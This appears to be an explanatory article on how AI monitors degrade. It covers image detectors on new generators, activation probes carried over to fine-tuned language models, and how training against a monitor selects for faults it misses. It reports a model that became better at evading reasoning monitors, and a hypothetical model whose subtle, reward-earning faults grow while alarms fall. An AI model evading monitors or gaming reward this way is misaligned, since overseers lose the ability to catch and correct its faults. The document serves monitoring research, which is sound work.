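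Detectors have now nearly solved the 2023 benchmark. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 97.3% for a detector trained only on ProGAN images and the matching photographs. But good results on older generators are weak evidence of how well a detector will work on current ones.

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, and an equal number of real images on similar subjects. It tested 15 existing detectors as released. Twelve of them each detected less than 12% of the generated images. No detector's average precision exceeded 59.2%, so changing the cut-off would not have helped much.

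They then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the images and tested them on the rest, as well as on two other recent datasets, DailyBench and Treasure-37. Each cell gives the share of real images that the detector recognized, followed by the share of generated ones:

| Version and test images | Wang and colleagues' detector | Ojha and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| As released, on AIGI-26 | 96.2% / 9.4% | 54.8% / 50.9% |
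| Retrained, on AIGI-26 | 83.1% / 86.6% | 77.9% / 79.2% |
| Retrained, on DailyBench | 48.8% / 83.5% | 14.2% / 91.6% |
| Retrained, on Treasure-37 | 56.0% / 80.0% | 32.5% / 91.4% |

The CLIP features that worked in 2023 did hardly better than guessing on AIGI-26. Both designs could still learn to detect the new generators (second row), so the main problem was their old training data.

On the other two datasets, the detectors typically made the opposite error, classifying real images as generated. The retrained CLIP detector did this with 86% of DailyBench's real images. One possible reason is that the detectors learned to recognize too narrow a range of real images, since all those in AIGI-26 came from a single collection. Developers therefore need to test detectors on new real images as well as new generated ones.

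Other tests found a smaller loss. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) trained five detectors on the same data and compared their AUC on 33 generators with their AUC on the 14 newest. On the newest generators, the detectors scored between 0.3 points higher and 5.9 points lower, and the best detector fell from 96.1 to 93.4. These detectors may have had better training data than the ones Ding and colleagues tested as released. The comparison also understates the loss, because the 33 generators include the 14 newest.

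The choice of generators in the training data can matter more than their age. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of scientific figures, a detector trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana was 97.57% accurate on that generator's figures but only 28.40% accurate on GPT-generated ones. The same design averaged 95.58% when trained on both. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) also attribute detectors' failures to narrow coverage in the training data. They widen it by steering a generator towards realistic images that are hard for the detector to classify, then training the detector on them.

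### Monitors that read text and monitors that read activations

A language model can have either kind of monitor. A text classifier reads the prompt or the answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. A typical probe takes the activations x from one layer, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

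score = w · x + b.

The probe's weights are useful only if each position in the list x keeps its meaning. If someone renumbers the activations throughout a model and rearranges the model's weights to match, the model will produce exactly the same text as before, so a text classifier's scores won't change. But the probe will multiply each of its weights by the wrong number, and its scores will be meaningless.

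Two models trained from different random starting weights don't number their activations in the same way, and often don't have the same number of them. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used probes with 3,584 weights for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, so neither probe could run on the other model. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights and may keep most of the base model's internal organization. Tsatsos cites earlier work on models with deliberately planted backdoors, in which a direction found in one model's activations also worked in other models with the same base, but not in models with a different base.

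A text classifier can run on any model's text, though it may be inaccurate if a new model writes differently. Replacing the model does not directly affect a classifier that reads only users' prompts.

Developers might instead ask the new model itself to do the monitoring, but a model can be bad at recognizing its own text. In a pilot test for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged short German chat messages, including some they had written. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. In the main study of six open-weight models, both probes and simple classifiers based on word sequences separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not. When probes were moved between a base model and its post-trained version, they lost little accuracy if they read activations at the text itself,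 but more if they read them at the point where the model was about to answer.

### Probes on fine-tuned successors

Tsatsos tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after the model is fine-tuned. He trained probes on four base models, using 450 prompts from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that contain the same alarming words, such as questions about killing a person and killing a computer process. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two fine-tuned versions of its base model. One was trained on reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1, and the other was the developer's own chat model.

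The table shows the AUC on a separate benchmark, OR-Bench, where the probes had to separate toxic prompts from benign ones that sound harmful:

| Base model | Base model itself | DeepSeek-R1 successor | Chat successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.851 |

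The ranking changed little with the model and more with the prompts, since the same probes had scored 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest prompts held out from training. A classifier using only the words of the prompt scored 0.640 on OR-Bench, so the probes' advantage over it ranged from very small to large.

At their default cut-off, the probes raised more false alarms on the newer models, flagging 29–42% of the benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the DeepSeek-R1 successors. False alarms can increase while the AUC stays nearly constant if all the scores rise by about the same amount. Suppose that benign prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A probe that flags every score above 0 then flags 31% of them. If a new model raises every prompt's score by 0.5, the probe flags 50%, although the order of the prompts is the same. A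 developer who moves a probe to a new model should therefore choose a new cut-off using labelled prompts run through that model.

Tsatsos also found that fine-tuning had turned the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17° to 35°. If safe and unsafe prompts form two equally large, round clouds, a turn of angle θ gives a probe moved from the original model a fraction cos θ of the separation that a new probe would have. For Qwen2.5-14B's DeepSeek-R1 successor, the angle was about 31°, and a new probe had an AUC of 0.923 on XSTest. Under this assumption, the turn alone should have reduced the AUC to about 0.89, but the moved probe reached 0.903. Part of the turn was probably in directions that the probe gives no weight, so that part didn't affect the score.

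All the successors come from two lineages, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and none was trained by reinforcement learning alone. Tsatsos examined checkpoints that were, but their activations were almost the same as those of their base models, so they would not have tested the probes. Longer reinforcement learning might change the activations more.

### Later checkpoints and simulated updates

Probes can also remain useful over a long stretch of pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer benchmark questions correctly. A probe fitted to Apertus-8B after 400,000 steps still had an AUC of 0.74 on the final checkpoint, more than two million steps later. The paper concludes that the link between activations and correctness is a property of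 the architecture. The evidence does not establish this, because checkpoints from one run also share their starting weights and training history. Predicting correctness is also a different task from detecting harmful behaviour.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much more pessimistic result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, which are lists of activations that summarize a text. They froze the classifier and added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, while the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Most of its errors had a confidence above 80%, so a developer who tracked only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

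Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as a shift of about 1°, but their formula implies a much larger one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. Adding it to an embedding of length 1 turns the embedding by about 31°.

Real fine-tuning can move activations as far as this noise does without harming probes as much. In Tsatsos's tests, the DeepSeek-R1 training rotated individual prompts' activations by roughly 16° to 38°, yet the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. This is probably because fine-tuning moves similar prompts in similar ways, whereas independent noise moves each one differently and scrambles their ranking. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently from their noise. Their experiment shows that a frozen classifier can fail without losing much confidence, but it doesn't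 measure how often model updates cause this.

### Drift and selection

In all these tests, the new model differed from the old one for reasons that probably had little to do with the monitor. A monitor may handle this kind of change, called drift, well or badly, but drift doesn't systematically push the new model towards behaviour that the monitor misses. Under selection, training has favoured that behaviour.

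Suppose a model produces 100 faulty outputs in every 1,000. A monitor flags the 90 obvious faults and misses the 10 subtle ones. Developers then penalize flagged outputs during training until only 5 obvious faults remain. If the subtle faults stay at 10, the model has improved a lot, but the monitor now catches only a third of its faults instead of 90%. If the subtle faults help the model earn reward and increase to 95, the model is as faulty as at the start, even though alarms have fallen by 94%.

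Even if no one uses the monitor's score as a reward, developers select on it when they remove flagged examples from the training data, or train several versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms. Replacing the monitor with a similar one doesn't help much. For example, Pathak and Dufour's face generators learned to fool one frozen classifier and also fooled others like it.

When a deployed model gets better at evading monitors, it can be hard to tell whether training favoured evasion or the model became more capable in general. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning in some of the company's tests. That result alone doesn't establish which explanation is right.

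New labelled examples can repair a monitor after drift or selection, but selection starts again if developers use the repaired monitor in training. They can avoid this by keeping one monitor out of all training and release decisions. They also need to check some outputs that no monitor has flagged, because the number of alarms doesn't include the faults that monitors miss. If 1% of unflagged outputs are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty output.
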